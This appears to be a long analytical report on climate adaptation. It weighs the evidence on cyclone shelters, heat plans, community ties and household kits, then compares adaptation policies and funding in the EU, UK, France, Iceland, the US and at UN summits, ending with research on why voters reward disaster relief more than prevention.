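Campaigners used to cite 3°C of warming as an example of the failure governments had to avoid. In *How the EU adaptation framework vastly underplays the risk*, Shread-Hewitt and Thierry (2026) object that it is now becoming a planning assumption, because the EU's scientific advisers want Europe to prepare for 2.8 to 3.3°C by 2100. They worry about institutions turning a catastrophe into a scenario that civil servants and banks can use. Planning for 3°C, they write, "doesn't make it survivable - but it makes it seem so". They argue that once officials measure resilience against 3°C, it begins to look like something a well-run country could manage, though they do not accuse anyone of wanting that much warming.

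Shread-Hewitt and Thierry also argue that the plans assume governments will be capable of carrying them out. The EU's advisers warn that climate damage could destabilise Europe's economy and society if adaptation falls short, but Shread-Hewitt and Thierry expect governments to be trying to adapt while that destabilisation is already happening. They add that Europe could not insulate itself from failed harvests, financial losses and unrest elsewhere, and they criticise the advisers for not mentioning the Atlantic circulation.

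The point about weak governments is the stronger of the two, and planners could act on it without settling whether 3°C has become normal. A plan that works only if every ministry performs well does not prepare a country for 3°C, even if it assumes that much warming. Planners could test a flood plan, for example, against a decade in which the treasury delivers half the promised money and two large floods arrive a year apart.

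Shread-Hewitt and Thierry acknowledge the planners' main answer to the objection about normalisation, that prudent governments cannot prepare only for hopeful outcomes. Current policies point to nearly 3°C of warming, and a railway built for 1.5°C would buckle in that heat. Planners can also reply that a reference level is not a target. In 2023 the same EU advisers recommended cutting emissions by 90 to 95 per cent by 2040, which suggests they had not come to accept 3°C.

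Neither side has much direct evidence. Researchers could tell a random half of a sample that their government is preparing for 3°C of warming, then ask everyone how bad 3°C would be and what they would pay to avoid it. The experiments on adaptation suggest that the news might alarm as many people as it reassured, but those experiments were about irrigation, soil and sea walls, not official warming levels. Researchers could also check whether countries that adopt a high reference level later weaken their emissions targets more often than similar countries without one.

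In the meantime, officials could publish the reference level with a list of what they expect to lose at 3°C even if every measure works. The list would make it harder to mistake the plan for a promise of safety, and engineers could keep building to the same standard.

### Which claim has the best support

The claim about despair has the best support, but only in the narrow sense that people are probably less likely to act once they believe nothing they do will matter. The activists who kept such thoughts out of their meetings believed this, and the slump after Copenhagen is consistent with it. The evidence does not fit well with the broader claim that expecting disaster makes people passive. In several surveys, the people most worried about the future were also the most willing to act.

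Researchers have tested moral hazard more directly, and have mostly not found it among ordinary citizens. It is still reasonable to suspect it in governments with tight budgets, and normalisation is plausible but untested. Governments therefore have little reason to avoid discussing flood defences for fear that voters will lose interest in cutting emissions. People who write about collapse have better reason to avoid calling it inevitable, since that claim is the part of their message most likely to discourage action and has the least evidence behind it.

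## Does preparation work, and for whom?

Flood defences that protect nobody waste money, even if they don't weaken support for emissions cuts. The benefits of preparation are hard to measure because researchers have to estimate how many people the same storm or heatwave would have killed without it. They have done this fairly well for public warning systems, less well for help between neighbours, and hardly at all for emergency kits.

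### Cyclones in Bangladesh

The cyclone of November 1970 killed more than 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, according to *A comprehensive review on sustainable coastal zone management in Bangladesh*. In 1972 the new country's government and the Red Crescent founded the Cyclone Preparedness Programme, whose volunteers pass on warnings and help with first aid and rescue. The government also built shelters, some of which are also used as schools. They usually have an open ground floor and a first floor about 3.7 metres up, so the storm surge can pass underneath.

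| Cyclone | Strength (Category 5 is strongest) | Deaths in Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| Bhola, 1970 | Category 3 | 300,000 or more |
| Gorky, 1991 | Category 5 | About 139,000 |
| Sidr, 2007 | Category 4 | About 3,500 |
| Amphan, 2020 | Weaker by the time it came ashore, in India | About 20 |

The figures for Cyclone Gorky come from *Increasing the provision of mental health care for vulnerable, disaster-affected people*. The storm showed that warnings are not enough. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters* (Alam, 2026) reports that the alerts reached the coast, but many people distrusted them, feared burglars or had no shelter to go to.

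Some of the later improvement may be luck. Sidr was weaker than Gorky, and part of its force fell on the Sundarbans, a mangrove forest with few residents. No Category 4 cyclone has struck Bangladesh since. *The Human Impact of Tropical Cyclones* attributes more than two-thirds of the world's cyclone deaths between 1980 and 2009 to two storms, Gorky and Nargis, which hit Myanmar in 2008. Because so few storms cause most of the deaths, a country could have low death tolls for decades without being well prepared.

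Nargis is also the best evidence that more than luck was involved. It struck a low-lying delta six months after Sidr, at similar strength, and killed about 138,000 people. Myanmar had few shelters, and its military government did little to warn people. The two coasts differ, but geography alone is unlikely to explain a fortyfold difference in deaths.

The shelters have not protected everyone equally. *Lived-Experience of Women's Well-Being in the Cyclone Shelters of Coastal Bangladesh* reports that women made up 93 per cent of the dead in 1991 and almost 83 per cent in 2007. By custom, women were expected to stay indoors, care for children and the old, and keep away from men outside the family, and many therefore left home late. Far fewer women died in 2007 than in 1991.

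Many people still prefer to stay at home or in a sturdy house nearby during a storm. Alam interviewed 362 heads of coastal households, all over 59 and four-fifths of them men, so younger people may think differently. Alam recommends building stronger homes as well as more shelters.

### Heat plans in Europe

Europe had about 71,000 more deaths than normal in the summer of 2003, according to *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2022*. Many governments then adopted heat prevention plans. A basic plan is a weather alert. Under a fuller plan, staff also telephone frail people, hospitals prepare for more patients, and cities open cool rooms.

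Urban, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness of heat prevention plans in reducing heat-related mortality across Europe*, studied 102 places in 14 countries between 1990 and 2019. After allowing for long-term trends in each region, they found the plans were associated with 25 per cent fewer deaths from extreme heat, or about 14,600 deaths avoided.

That is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the plans saved all those lives. An earlier study of nine cities found that the risk fell in Athens, which had no plan, and did not fall significantly in London, Budapest or Valencia, which had plans. Urban and colleagues also found no significant difference between elaborate plans and basic ones. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from the alert. Or perhaps the 2003 disaster made people more careful, and some of the benefit attributed to the plans came from that. There is very little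 evidence from poorer countries. *Evaluation of community-based heat adaptation interventions* found 16 studies of heat plans and deaths, of which only one, in India, came from a low- or middle-income country.

Preparation for heat appears to have failed in Europe over the past two summers. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimate in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe* that heat killed 50,391 people in 854 European cities between June and August 2026. The equivalent estimate for 2025 was 24,400, according to This is Beirut's *Research Links Thousands of Deaths in Europe This Summer to Climate Change*. Beament (2026) gives a figure of 28,000 for 2003 in *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves*.

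Researchers calculated these estimates from each city's temperatures and the past relationship between heat and deaths there. The estimates therefore measure how dangerous the weather was, not whether the plans worked. They would have been the same even if a new plan had saved thousands of people in 2026.

Actual death counts are more useful, and France has good ones. Santé publique France, in *5,764 excess deaths in France during the heat wave* (2026), reports that the heatwave from 17 June to 2 July 2026 was more intense than that of August 2003. Deaths were 36 per cent above normal, an excess of 5,764. Leicester (2026), in *France Saw 5,700 More Deaths Than Usual During Historic June Heat Wave*, puts the 2003 excess at about 15,000. Excess deaths were therefore about 60 per cent lower in 2026, despite more intense heat and a larger, older population.

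The heat plan probably explains only part of this. A 25 per cent cut would have reduced 15,000 deaths to about 11,000, not to fewer than 6,000. Either the French plan is much better than average, or other changes helped, such as more air conditioning. Timing may also have mattered, because the 2003 heatwave came in August, when many relatives and doctors were on holiday. But France was already coping better by July 2006, when a heatwave killed about 2,100 people. Anne Fouillet and colleagues calculated that it would have killed about 6,500 if the French had still been as vulnerable as before 2003.

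Adaptation can work and still leave many people dead. *Plus de 8 000 morts pendant les canicules* (Picard, 2026) reports 8,117 excess deaths during hot spells in France over the whole of summer 2026. (The official 2025 figure of 5,722 is not comparable because it counts heat deaths across the entire summer, including those outside hot spells.) People aged 75 and over made up two-thirds of the dead in June, but deaths rose in every age group from 15 upwards. A plan built around phoning pensioners does little for younger people at risk, such as roofers.

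Barnes and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of the 2026 deaths to human-caused warming, which means warming nearly tripled the death toll. A measure that prevents a quarter of deaths on the hottest days offsets only a small part of that increase.

### Neighbours and local groups

In *Building Resilience* (2012), the American political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared how communities recovered from earthquakes in Tokyo and Kobe, the 2004 tsunami in southern India and Hurricane Katrina. He found that social ties predicted recovery better than wealth, aid or the amount of damage did.

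Aldrich and the economist Yasuyuki Sawada then studied survival in 133 Japanese towns, cities and villages hit by the 2011 tsunami, which killed between zero and 10 per cent of residents in each. Higher waves killed more people, but places with stronger social ties lost fewer than expected from wave height alone. This is probably because people knew which neighbours couldn't walk and carried them uphill.

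Researchers can't assign friendships at random, and they usually measure them indirectly, for example through crime rates or voter turnout. A town with little crime may also be richer or have better roads. The samples can also be small. In *Heat Wave* (2002), the sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two poor, adjacent districts of Chicago during the 1995 heatwave. The one with busy streets and shops had a death rate about a tenth of the other's, but those rates were based on only 3 deaths in one district and 19 in the other. A larger study of the same heatwave, by Jan Semenza and colleagues, found that living alone roughly doubled the odds of dying, while a working air conditioner cut them by about 70 per cent.

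Strong ties can also harm people outside the group. Aldrich found that some well-organised Indian villages left widows and lower-caste families out of tsunami aid. In New Orleans, the neighbourhoods with the most active residents were better at keeping out trailers for people left homeless by Hurricane Katrina.

It is harder to show that people can create such ties on purpose and thereby save lives. A project in Los Angeles County compared eight communities that built local resilience coalitions with eight that received standard preparedness advice, but it measured planning and partnerships, not survival. Transition Towns, Deep Adaptation groups and the local groups that SAFER wants may well reduce deaths or damage in a disaster, but no published evaluation appears to show whether they do.

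Public services support the better-tested forms of neighbourly help. Bangladesh's volunteers rely on government forecasts and shelters. *Global Warming and the Elderly* cites a Canadian heat programme that included phoning patients to check on them. After the programme began, about 2.5 fewer people died each day than in the years just before.

### Household kits

In 2016 the nursing researcher Tara Heagele reviewed the literature on disaster supply kits and found no evidence that they improve survival or recovery. Kits can still be worthwhile, because a torch, a radio, drinking water and a week's spare medicine are cheap, and a family that can manage for three days frees emergency crews to help others.

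Stockpiling gets harder the longer a disruption lasts. Four people need about 36 litres of drinking water and 7 kilograms of dry food for three days. For three months they need more than a tonne of water and 210 kilograms of food, not counting water for washing or cooking. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, households went without electricity for 84 days on average and without water for 68, according to a survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues. Household stockpiles also can't replace medical care such as dialysis, and the survey's respondents attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted care.

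Kits should also protect against what kills people in disasters. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the winter storm and blackouts of February 2021. About two-thirds were from cold, and 19 were from carbon monoxide, which generators and indoor barbecues give off. Blankets and a carbon monoxide alarm would have helped more of these people than food would have.

There is much better evidence for air conditioning than for any emergency kit. Alan Barreca and colleagues found that air conditioning explains most of the sharp fall in American deaths on very hot days since 1960. But it stops working when the power fails. Brian Stone and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a citywide blackout during a heatwave could kill nearly 13,000 people in Phoenix, Arizona.

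### Limits to adaptation, and measures that backfire

Adaptation reaches its limit when it can no longer prevent intolerable loss. Coral reefs have a hard limit. No known technique can keep a large reef alive once the water has been too hot for too long, and the people who fish there then have to find another living.

A soft limit exists only because money or institutions are lacking. Engineers know how to build a house that withstands a cyclone, but the coastal families in Alam's study, who have six or seven members and an income of about $120 a month, can't afford one. A storm surge that people can survive in a concrete house can kill those living in a tin one nearby.

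Some measures make matters worse, an outcome researchers call maladaptation. A sea wall can do this by attracting new homes to the land behind it. In Bangladesh, engineers began ringing low coastal islands with earth embankments in the 1960s to keep salt water off the fields. The embankments protected the crops but also kept out the silt that each high tide used to leave behind. The soil inside compacted and the land sank, while the tides outside rose higher because the embankments confined them to narrower channels.

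Leslie Auerbach, Steven Goodbred and colleagues reported in 2015 that the embanked land had lost 1 to 1.5 metres of height relative to high tide, while the unembanked mangrove forest next to it had stayed fairly stable. Global sea level had risen by only about a tenth of a metre over the same period. When Cyclone Aila broke the banks in 2009, the sea flooded some of the embanked islands twice a day for up to two years.

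The flooding also left tens of centimetres of new silt, which suggested a remedy. Some communities now deliberately open an embankment, let tidal silt raise one low area over several years, and then move on to the next. This works only if somebody compensates the farmers whose fields are under water.

### Who pays, and who goes without

Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, according to UNEP's latest estimate, reported in Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026). In 2024 they received $28.2–31.7 billion in public money from abroad, about a tenth of that need and only a billion dollars more than the year before. The 2024 figure excludes what these countries spend from their own budgets, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. But the $305 billion excludes the private sector's own needs, which could double the estimate.

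In 2025, governments agreed to aim to triple adaptation funding by 2035. That would provide $85–120 billion a year, or 20 to 29 per cent of the need. Those percentages fit the higher figure of $420 billion a year in Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026), which is probably the same need in 2035 prices.

Current adaptation funding comes to less than $5 a year per person in the developing world. The Climate Change Committee's £11 billion a year for Britain is about £160 per person. Many unprotected people therefore face soft limits to adaptation, which more money could move.

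### How far each approach can reach

Planned adaptation has the best record, but warming reduces its benefits. Heat now kills 1,400 to 3,000 people a year in the UK. On the Climate Change Committee's projections, it would still kill 2,250 to 7,500 a year by 2050 if a new measure worked as well as the average heat plan, so the UK would also need cooler buildings.

The IPCC's 2022 assessment projected soft limits to adaptation for several staple crops by 2°C of warming, particularly in the tropics. It projected that by 3°C some water management methods would reach soft limits in many regions and hard limits in parts of Europe. A rich country can probably protect most of its people at 2°C if it spends the money. At 3°C it would have to give up some places and activities however much it spent, and many poorer countries would reach that point earlier.

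This evidence gives some support to transformative adaptation. Women in Bangladesh and poor families in tin houses died because of custom and poverty as well as wind and water, and a higher embankment doesn't change custom or poverty. But there is much less evidence on whether large social reforms reduce disaster deaths than on whether warnings do. The reserves and emergency foods proposed for global catastrophes have never been tested in one.

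Local preparation can substitute for state help for a few days. One widely cited estimate is that neighbours, rather than emergency crews, dug out about three-quarters of the people trapped by the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The evidence is much less encouraging over months or years. Somalia had been without an effective central government for two decades when drought struck in 2010. Clans, traders and money-transfer firms had kept much of daily life going, yet about 258,000 people died in the famine that followed. War and restrictions on aid made the famine far worse.

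Daniel Maxwell and Nisar Majid, who studied the famine, found that families with relatives in cities or abroad were more likely to get through it, because those relatives could send money. Minority groups with few such contacts suffered most. Close neighbours could often do little to help because they were starving too. A Deep Adaptation group that wants to prepare for a failing state should therefore build ties well beyond its own town, though these would help little if collapse came everywhere at once.

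## What governments have adopted and what they have left out

The preparations with the best record, such as cyclone shelters and heat plans, depend on governments to run them. Many governments now have an adaptation plan, but these plans range from press releases to legal duties with budgets. A fair comparison has to cover what advisers or campaigners proposed, what became binding, how much funding was provided and what ministers dropped.

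### The European Union

The European Climate Law of 2021 requires EU countries to adopt adaptation plans. In 2023, the European Commission found that most of them had a framework but were weak at carrying it out. Each country also chose its own warming assumptions, so two neighbours on the same river could prepare for different levels of flooding.

In February 2026 the EU's scientific advisers recommended that everyone use the same reference range, 2.8 to 3.3°C of global warming by 2100. Edenhofer and the other advisers chose a cautious range. They estimate that, on current policies, warming has a more than two in three chance of staying below 2.8°C and a more than nine in ten chance of staying below 3.3°C.

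The European Commission's *European Climate Resilience Law* (2026), a draft regulation of 27 October, includes much of what the advisers wanted. Cox, Klein and colleagues (2026) go through its articles in detail in *The EU's climate resilience framework is a positive step*. They advised the Commission on the draft, so they are well informed but not neutral.

| The advisers' recommendation | The Commission's draft |
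|---|---|
| Plan for 2.8–3.3°C by 2100 | 1.5°C in 2030, 2°C in 2050 and 3°C in 2100 |
| Test plans against worse pathways | Compulsory in risk assessments |
| Regular risk assessments to a common standard | A European one by June 2028 and every five years after; national ones by June 2029; little guidance on method |
| Measurable targets, for example for 2030 and 2040 | Indicators of progress, but no binding targets |
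| Clear responsibility for managing risks | A "risk owner" for each major risk |
| More adaptation money through the EU budget, and help with insurance | Existing funds and private investment; an insurance alliance to follow |

A risk owner is the public authority that has to manage a particular climate risk. Each country would name one for every major risk, plus a central authority to coordinate its national plan. This should make it harder for ministries to blame one another, but some risks fall under several ministries. In the summer of 2026, heat and drought disrupted farming, power stations, shipping and drinking water at the same time, according to the World Resources Institute's *EU Climate Resilience Framework Sets the Right Direction* (2026). Even if a country named a capable owner for each of the four, it could still have nobody with the power to decide which of them gets the water.

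A bigger gap in the draft is that it requires risk assessments and strategic plans to use the warming trajectory, but only encourages public institutions to take it into account in their other work, including building. A country could find in its national assessment that a hospital site will flood at 3°C, and its health authority could still build there. The draft does not directly cover private companies.

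The draft is fairly strong on tipping points. Shread-Hewitt and Thierry had criticised the advisers for leaving out the Atlantic circulation. The draft would require every national and European assessment to cover tipping points, extreme but unlikely outcomes, and failures that spread from one system to another. The Commission also plans an observatory to study tipping points.

The European Commission dropped binding targets from its planned climate resilience framework before the draft appeared, according to EPRS's *European integrated framework for climate resilience* (2026), a European Parliament research briefing from September. The Commission also planned to leave out the "do no significant harm" principle, which is meant to stop spending on one environmental goal from damaging another. At that stage it intended to make national plans a condition for receiving EU funds, which would give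 governments a strong reason to write plans, though not necessarily good ones.

The European Commission estimates that Europe needs to invest about €70 billion a year in adaptation, but it offers no new fund on that scale. The World Resources Institute lists existing EU money, national budgets, private investment and €30 billion promised by the European Investment Bank as sources of funding. Even if the bank provided it all in one year, its €30 billion would cover only about five months of the need. Euronews' *Europe must prepare for a 3°C warmer world, EU climate chief warns* (2026) adds that there is no new money to help households adapt.

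The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *EUs klimaberedskapslov* (2026), puts recent losses from climate damage at €50 billion a year. That is less than the investment the Commission wants, so the spending makes economic sense only if damage would otherwise grow or if the value of saving lives is included. Both are reasonable assumptions. The release also says returns on adaptation "can reach" more than ten times the investment, but it does not present this as the average.

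The European Parliament and the member states' ministers must both approve the draft before it becomes law. The ministers have provisionally scheduled a debate for 11 December 2026. Public comments are open until 31 December, according to PwC's *European climate resilience and risk management*. In June a senior Commission official told Agence Europe that concern about climate risks was winning over politicians of most parties (*Commission expects support from across political spectrum*). But if negotiations take eighteen months, which is common for EU laws, the regulation will pass only about two months before the first European assessment is due.

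### The United Kingdom

Britain has also now set an official warming level for government planning, though only for 2050. In *Letter from Emma Hardy MP to Baroness Brown*, Hardy, the water minister, asked the Climate Change Committee (CCC) what minimum level of warming the government should plan for. The committee recommended 2°C by 2050, and ministers adopted that figure for every department on 13 July 2026. They set no level for 2100, for which the committee wants planners to consider 4°C.

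*Building a more resilient UK* (2026), from the environment department, Defra, describes the rest of the package. The government promised to set measurable objectives, but only in its next adaptation programme, in 2028. It committed up to £30 million to research, with £13 million for better climate projections from the Met Office and £17 million for a centre to study which adaptation measures work. Groups of English councils known as combined authorities will share £3 million to assess risks and write plans.

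The research centre fills a real gap, since nobody has good evidence on many kinds of adaptation. But the whole package comes to £33 million, and the Climate Change Committee (CCC) thinks Britain needs about £11 billion a year. The comparison is slightly unfair because the government also funds adaptation in other ways, such as the £7.9 billion for flood defences over ten years promised in its 2025 infrastructure strategy. Even so, in the CCC's *Response to the government's new climate adaptation package*, its chair, Baroness Brown, welcomed the new planning level but asked for "significantly more funding".

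The government has promised measurable objectives, which the Climate Change Act does not require. In 2024 the High Court rejected a case brought by Friends of the Earth and two people affected by climate change, who argued that the current programme's objectives were too vague to be lawful. A future government could return to vague objectives unless Parliament changes the Act.

Little had followed by December. *Taking climate adaptation seriously* (2026), from the left-leaning economic policy digest New Economy Brief, complains that ministers said nothing about the legal maximum workplace temperature the CCC had recommended, and that their main response to the summer was to ban disposable barbecues. In *The government must take more responsibility for climate adaptation*, the Green MP Ramsay (2026) blames the way ministers divide the work. The environment department leads on adaptation but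 doesn't control hospitals or railways, and it lacks the budget to pay others to act. Ramsay wants a cabinet minister for adaptation, with a unit in the prime minister's office.

Britain has cut its climate aid to other countries at the same time. ECIU's *Climate Change Committee's 'Well Adapted UK' report*, a comment from a climate and energy think tank, notes that the government cancelled half of its pledged contributions to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for emissions cuts and adaptation in poorer countries. The pledge was £1.62 billion, so the cut comes to about £800 million, more than twenty times the July package.

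### The assessments that British ministers held back

Two British government assessments of how environmental damage could threaten the country became controversial in 2026 because ministers had not wanted to publish them.

The first is *Global Biodiversity Loss, Ecosystem Collapse and National Security*. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which includes the heads of the intelligence agencies, helped produce it, and the government planned to release it in October 2025. BusinessGreen's *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* says the prime minister's office reportedly blocked it for being too negative. Ruth Chambers of the think tank Green Alliance then made a freedom of information request. REDD-Monitor's *How the UK government suppressed, then ignored, its own report* says officials first refused on national security grounds, then reviewed the decision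 and, to her surprise, published a version on 20 January 2026.

That 14-page version, which openDemocracy describes as redacted, warns that every critical ecosystem is "on a pathway to collapse". It also warns that Britain would probably be unable to feed itself if countries began to compete for food, unless its food supplies became much more resilient. *The Times* and ITV News have each seen a fuller text. According to the summary in South Gloucestershire Council's *Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash*, ITV reported that the public version left out some of the most worrying impacts.

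A since-disbanded team of civil servants in the environment department wrote the second assessment in 2024 to brief whichever party won that year's election. It warned that Britain's food security was "at risk of catastrophic failure", possibly by 2030. Caroline Lucas, writing in *The Nerve*, says that officials left the assessment out of the handover documents and that it came to light only through a *Times* journalist. The government has not published it.

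Lucas calls both cases suppression. The word is fair for the first, since officials cancelled the launch and resisted a legal request. The evidence for the second is thinner, because departments write many papers for incoming ministers and do not hand over all of them. Both documents are also easy to misread. In the intelligence assessment, the collapse of an ecosystem means that a forest or reef loses its function beyond repair. The assessment does not predict that British society will collapse. It includes worst cases to help officials prepare, as they would for a pandemic or a terrorist attack. But hospitals, councils and food companies would have to do much of the preparing, and they have not seen the full text.

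### France

France started earlier than the EU and has gone further in turning its reference warming level into rules. In 2023, ministers consulted the public on preparing mainland France for 4°C of warming by 2100, the local equivalent of 3°C globally. The third national adaptation plan, adopted in March 2025, contains 52 measures based on that figure. A January 2026 decree added the warming trajectory to the environmental code. The trajectory has the same three global warming steps as the EU draft, so French officials would have little to change if the EU law passed.

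Part of the French plan already binds private employers. Since July 2025 they have had to protect workers whenever the weather service issues a heat warning, for example by changing working hours, providing shade or supplying at least three litres of water a day where there is no tap. The rule sets no maximum working temperature, but it still goes beyond anything British employers face.

Money is the weak point in France as well. Small towns now get less help to pay for building, although they have a clearer idea of the climate they should build for. In 2025 the government raised a fund for preventing natural disasters from €225 million to €300 million, but it cut its Green Fund, which helps councils both adapt and reduce emissions, from an initial €2.5 billion in the 2024 budget to €1.15 billion.

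### Iceland

Iceland has treated a single climate tipping point as a matter of national security, which no larger country has done. In October 2024, 44 scientists warned the Nordic governments in a letter that the risk of the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) shutting down had been greatly underestimated. Iceland would be among the countries worst affected, because the current keeps its harbours largely free of ice.

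Iceland's climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, asked for a briefing on the possible shutdown of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. He took the matter to the country's National Security Council in September 2025. The council had never before formally considered a specific climate threat. Ministries then had to stay alert to the danger and work out how a shutdown would affect energy, food, transport and infrastructure.

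Iceland's decision made officials responsible for the problem, much like the risk owners in the EU draft. The government did not announce a large stockpile or building programme alongside it, which is defensible while the risk is so uncertain. But Iceland imports most of its grain, and without reliable early-warning signals, it may have to build food reserves before it has a firm forecast.

### The United States

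In April 2025 the Trump administration cancelled Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), the main federal programme for protecting communities before disasters strike. BRIC gave states and towns grants for works such as storm drains, stronger power lines and flood walls. Its legal basis was a law that President Trump had signed in 2018. FEMA, which ran the programme, called it wasteful and political, and stopped projects it had already selected.

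Twenty states sued in July 2025, arguing that FEMA could not stop funding disaster prevention because Congress had told it to. In August, Judge Richard Stearns, in Massachusetts, temporarily barred the government from spending the money on anything else. In December he ruled that ending the programme had been unlawful and ordered FEMA to restore it. The states went back to court early in 2026 because FEMA was still not distributing the money, and in March the agency invited applications for a new round of grants.

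The programme survived, but the towns lost about a year. Such a delay can be expensive even if all the money eventually arrives, because building costs rise, permits expire and local councils give up on projects that depended on federal money. The case shows why it matters whether a commitment is binding. The states could enforce the statute behind BRIC, whereas Britain's July package is government policy, which a new government could quickly drop.

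The Trump administration has not rejected preparation altogether. In a March 2025 executive order, it told states, local governments and individuals to take a larger role. California can probably do this, but it is much harder for a poor rural county with two emergency staff and no engineer, the kind of place where federal help mattered most.

### The Antalya summit

Countries that cannot pay for their own adaptation depend partly on the annual UN climate summits, where governments have gradually made the Paris Agreement's vague adaptation goal more specific. They adopted 11 targets in 2023, and at Belém in 2025 they added 59 voluntary indicators and the aim of tripling adaptation finance by 2035.

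Efforts to secure money specifically for adaptation failed at Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, according to New Economy Brief. The Belém aim therefore has no dedicated funding. Poorer countries will have to keep seeking money from general climate funds, where adaptation has always struggled to compete with solar farms, which can repay a loan. A sea wall for a fishing village earns no income, so it usually needs a grant.

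International climate talks have done more to define progress on adaptation than to fund it. A government such as Bangladesh's can use the 59 indicators to show more precisely what it lacks, but they do not oblige anyone else to help.

### Advice to households

Many European governments now tell people to prepare for a few days without help. The most famous example is Sweden's brochure *In Case of Crisis or War*. The first edition dates from 1943, and the government sent the latest to every household in November 2024, six years after the previous one. In it, the government advises people to have enough water, food and medicine, and a way to keep warm, for at least a week, so that the authorities can help those who need it most.

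Norway recommends that households be able to manage on their own for a week, while Germany has long advised ten days and Finland advises three. The EU's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 encourages everyone in the EU to prepare to manage for at least 72 hours, and France published its own household guide later that year. All of this is advice, and nobody checks whether households follow it.

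Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine did more to prompt this advice than climate change did, but climate is part of the reasoning. *Spain Non paper Climate Resilience Framework*, a position paper from the Spanish environment ministry (MITECO), notes that the EU strategy treats climate change as a major risk. The Swedish brochure covers extreme weather alongside air raids and cyberattacks, and basic supplies such as a torch are useful in both storms and war.

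The advice assumes that someone will restore power and restock shops fairly soon, but many homes in Puerto Rico had no power for months after Hurricane Maria.

A few governments store food on a larger scale. Finland keeps a grain reserve meant to last more than six months. Norway closed its grain stores in 2003 but began to refill them in 2024. Ministers cited the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change, and aim to hold three months' supply by 2029.

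### Which ideas have reached government

Governments have taken ideas from all four positions, but they have mostly chosen the ones that cost little or leave existing arrangements alone.

| Position | Idea | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Planned adaptation | An official warming level for planners | In force in France; UK policy for 2050; proposed for the EU |
| | Measurable targets with deadlines | UK promises objectives in 2028; the EU draft has indicators instead |
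| | Funding that matches the official estimate of need | Not in the EU, the UK or international finance |
| Transformative adaptation | Moving whole communities with their consent | Rules and six completed moves in Fiji; one troubled case in Louisiana |
| | Changing ownership, or expanding public services, to reduce vulnerability | Not a main part of the EU, UK or French plans |
| Deep adaptation | Managing without normal supplies | Official advice in much of Europe, for 3 to 10 days |
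| | Giving up industrial ways of life in advance | No government |
| Preparing for any catastrophe | A strategy for basic needs when much else has failed | US law requires one; no public version |
| | Large food reserves | Finland; Norway is rebuilding its own |
| | Tipping points in official risk planning | Iceland, for the AMOC; proposed for all EU assessments |

Governments have adopted planned adaptation more than the other approaches, since its supporters wrote it for governments to use. They have mainly adopted its early stages, in which officials choose a warming level, assess the risks and decide who is responsible. These steps are useful and cost very little. Britain's £33 million and the EU's risk owners belong to these early stages, and the £11 billion and €70 billion belong to the next one.

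Supporters of transformative adaptation have influenced official language more than decisions. The European Parliament's researchers reported that the EU framework would include "just resilience", the idea that adaptation should not leave vulnerable people behind. The advisers had wanted to go further, with a formal test of who gains and loses from each relevant policy.

Deep adaptation's inclusion in the table does not mean it influenced governments. Swedish officials were telling people to store food decades before Jem Bendell wrote about collapse. They want households to hold out until normal life returns, which Bendell expects will not happen for many people.

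### Does any government plan for collapse?

No government appears to have published a plan that assumes its own society will collapse permanently. Several plan for parts of a collapse, but in each of these plans a working state survives to rebuild. Sweden prepares for war, Iceland studies what it would do if its climate changed abruptly, and British intelligence has considered a world in which countries fight over food.

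The American Act of 2022 comes closest to preparing for collapse because it requires a strategy for a time when state and local governments barely function, but the federal government is still supposed to run the response. Many countries also have secret plans to keep a government operating after a nuclear attack. These plans protect the chain of command, but they may include little about how a town of 6,000 people would get clean water in the second year after the attack.

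A plan for lasting collapse would have to settle questions that ordinary emergency plans can leave open, such as who could legally run a hospital or ration grain if the ministry no longer existed, and who would keep cooling the spent fuel at a nuclear power station if its owner could no longer pay the staff. Bendell raised the question of nuclear sites in a 2018 paper. It is one of the paper's more practical points, and a government could work through it without accepting his forecast of collapse. Ukraine's state did not collapse, but it has had to keep its nuclear plants safe through invasion, occupation and repeated losses of outside power.

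## Why preparation gains or lacks political support

Governments have mostly adopted the cheap parts of preparation, such as official warming levels and risk assessments. One explanation is that voters don't reward politicians for preventing disasters. Others involve how governments divide responsibility, how quickly public attention fades, professionals who avoid bad news, how campaigners present their case, and party politics. Researchers have tested some of these explanations much more thoroughly than others.

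### Relief wins votes, and prevention usually doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They then compared each county's results across elections, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better after spending more there.

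When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Over the same period, the federal government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness. The link between relief and votes may not be entirely causal, because presidents also sent more relief to counties that already supported them, though Healy and Malhotra allowed for each county's previous vote.

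They also estimated that a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by about 0.1 per cent, or $49 million. That is just over $7 saved for each dollar spent. Levees and drains keep protecting people after that, so the total rises to about $15 when later savings are included, discounted for wear and interest. The margin of error is wide, from roughly $3 to $27, and an additional project would probably save less than the average one.

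Who received the money mattered, because relief won votes only when the government paid individuals directly, and clearing debris from a whole town won none. Short memories do not explain well why voters rewarded relief but not preparation, since relief paid early in a president's term won about as many votes as relief paid in the final year. Confusion about who deserves the credit does not explain it well either, since preparation projects that began and ended under one president also won no votes.

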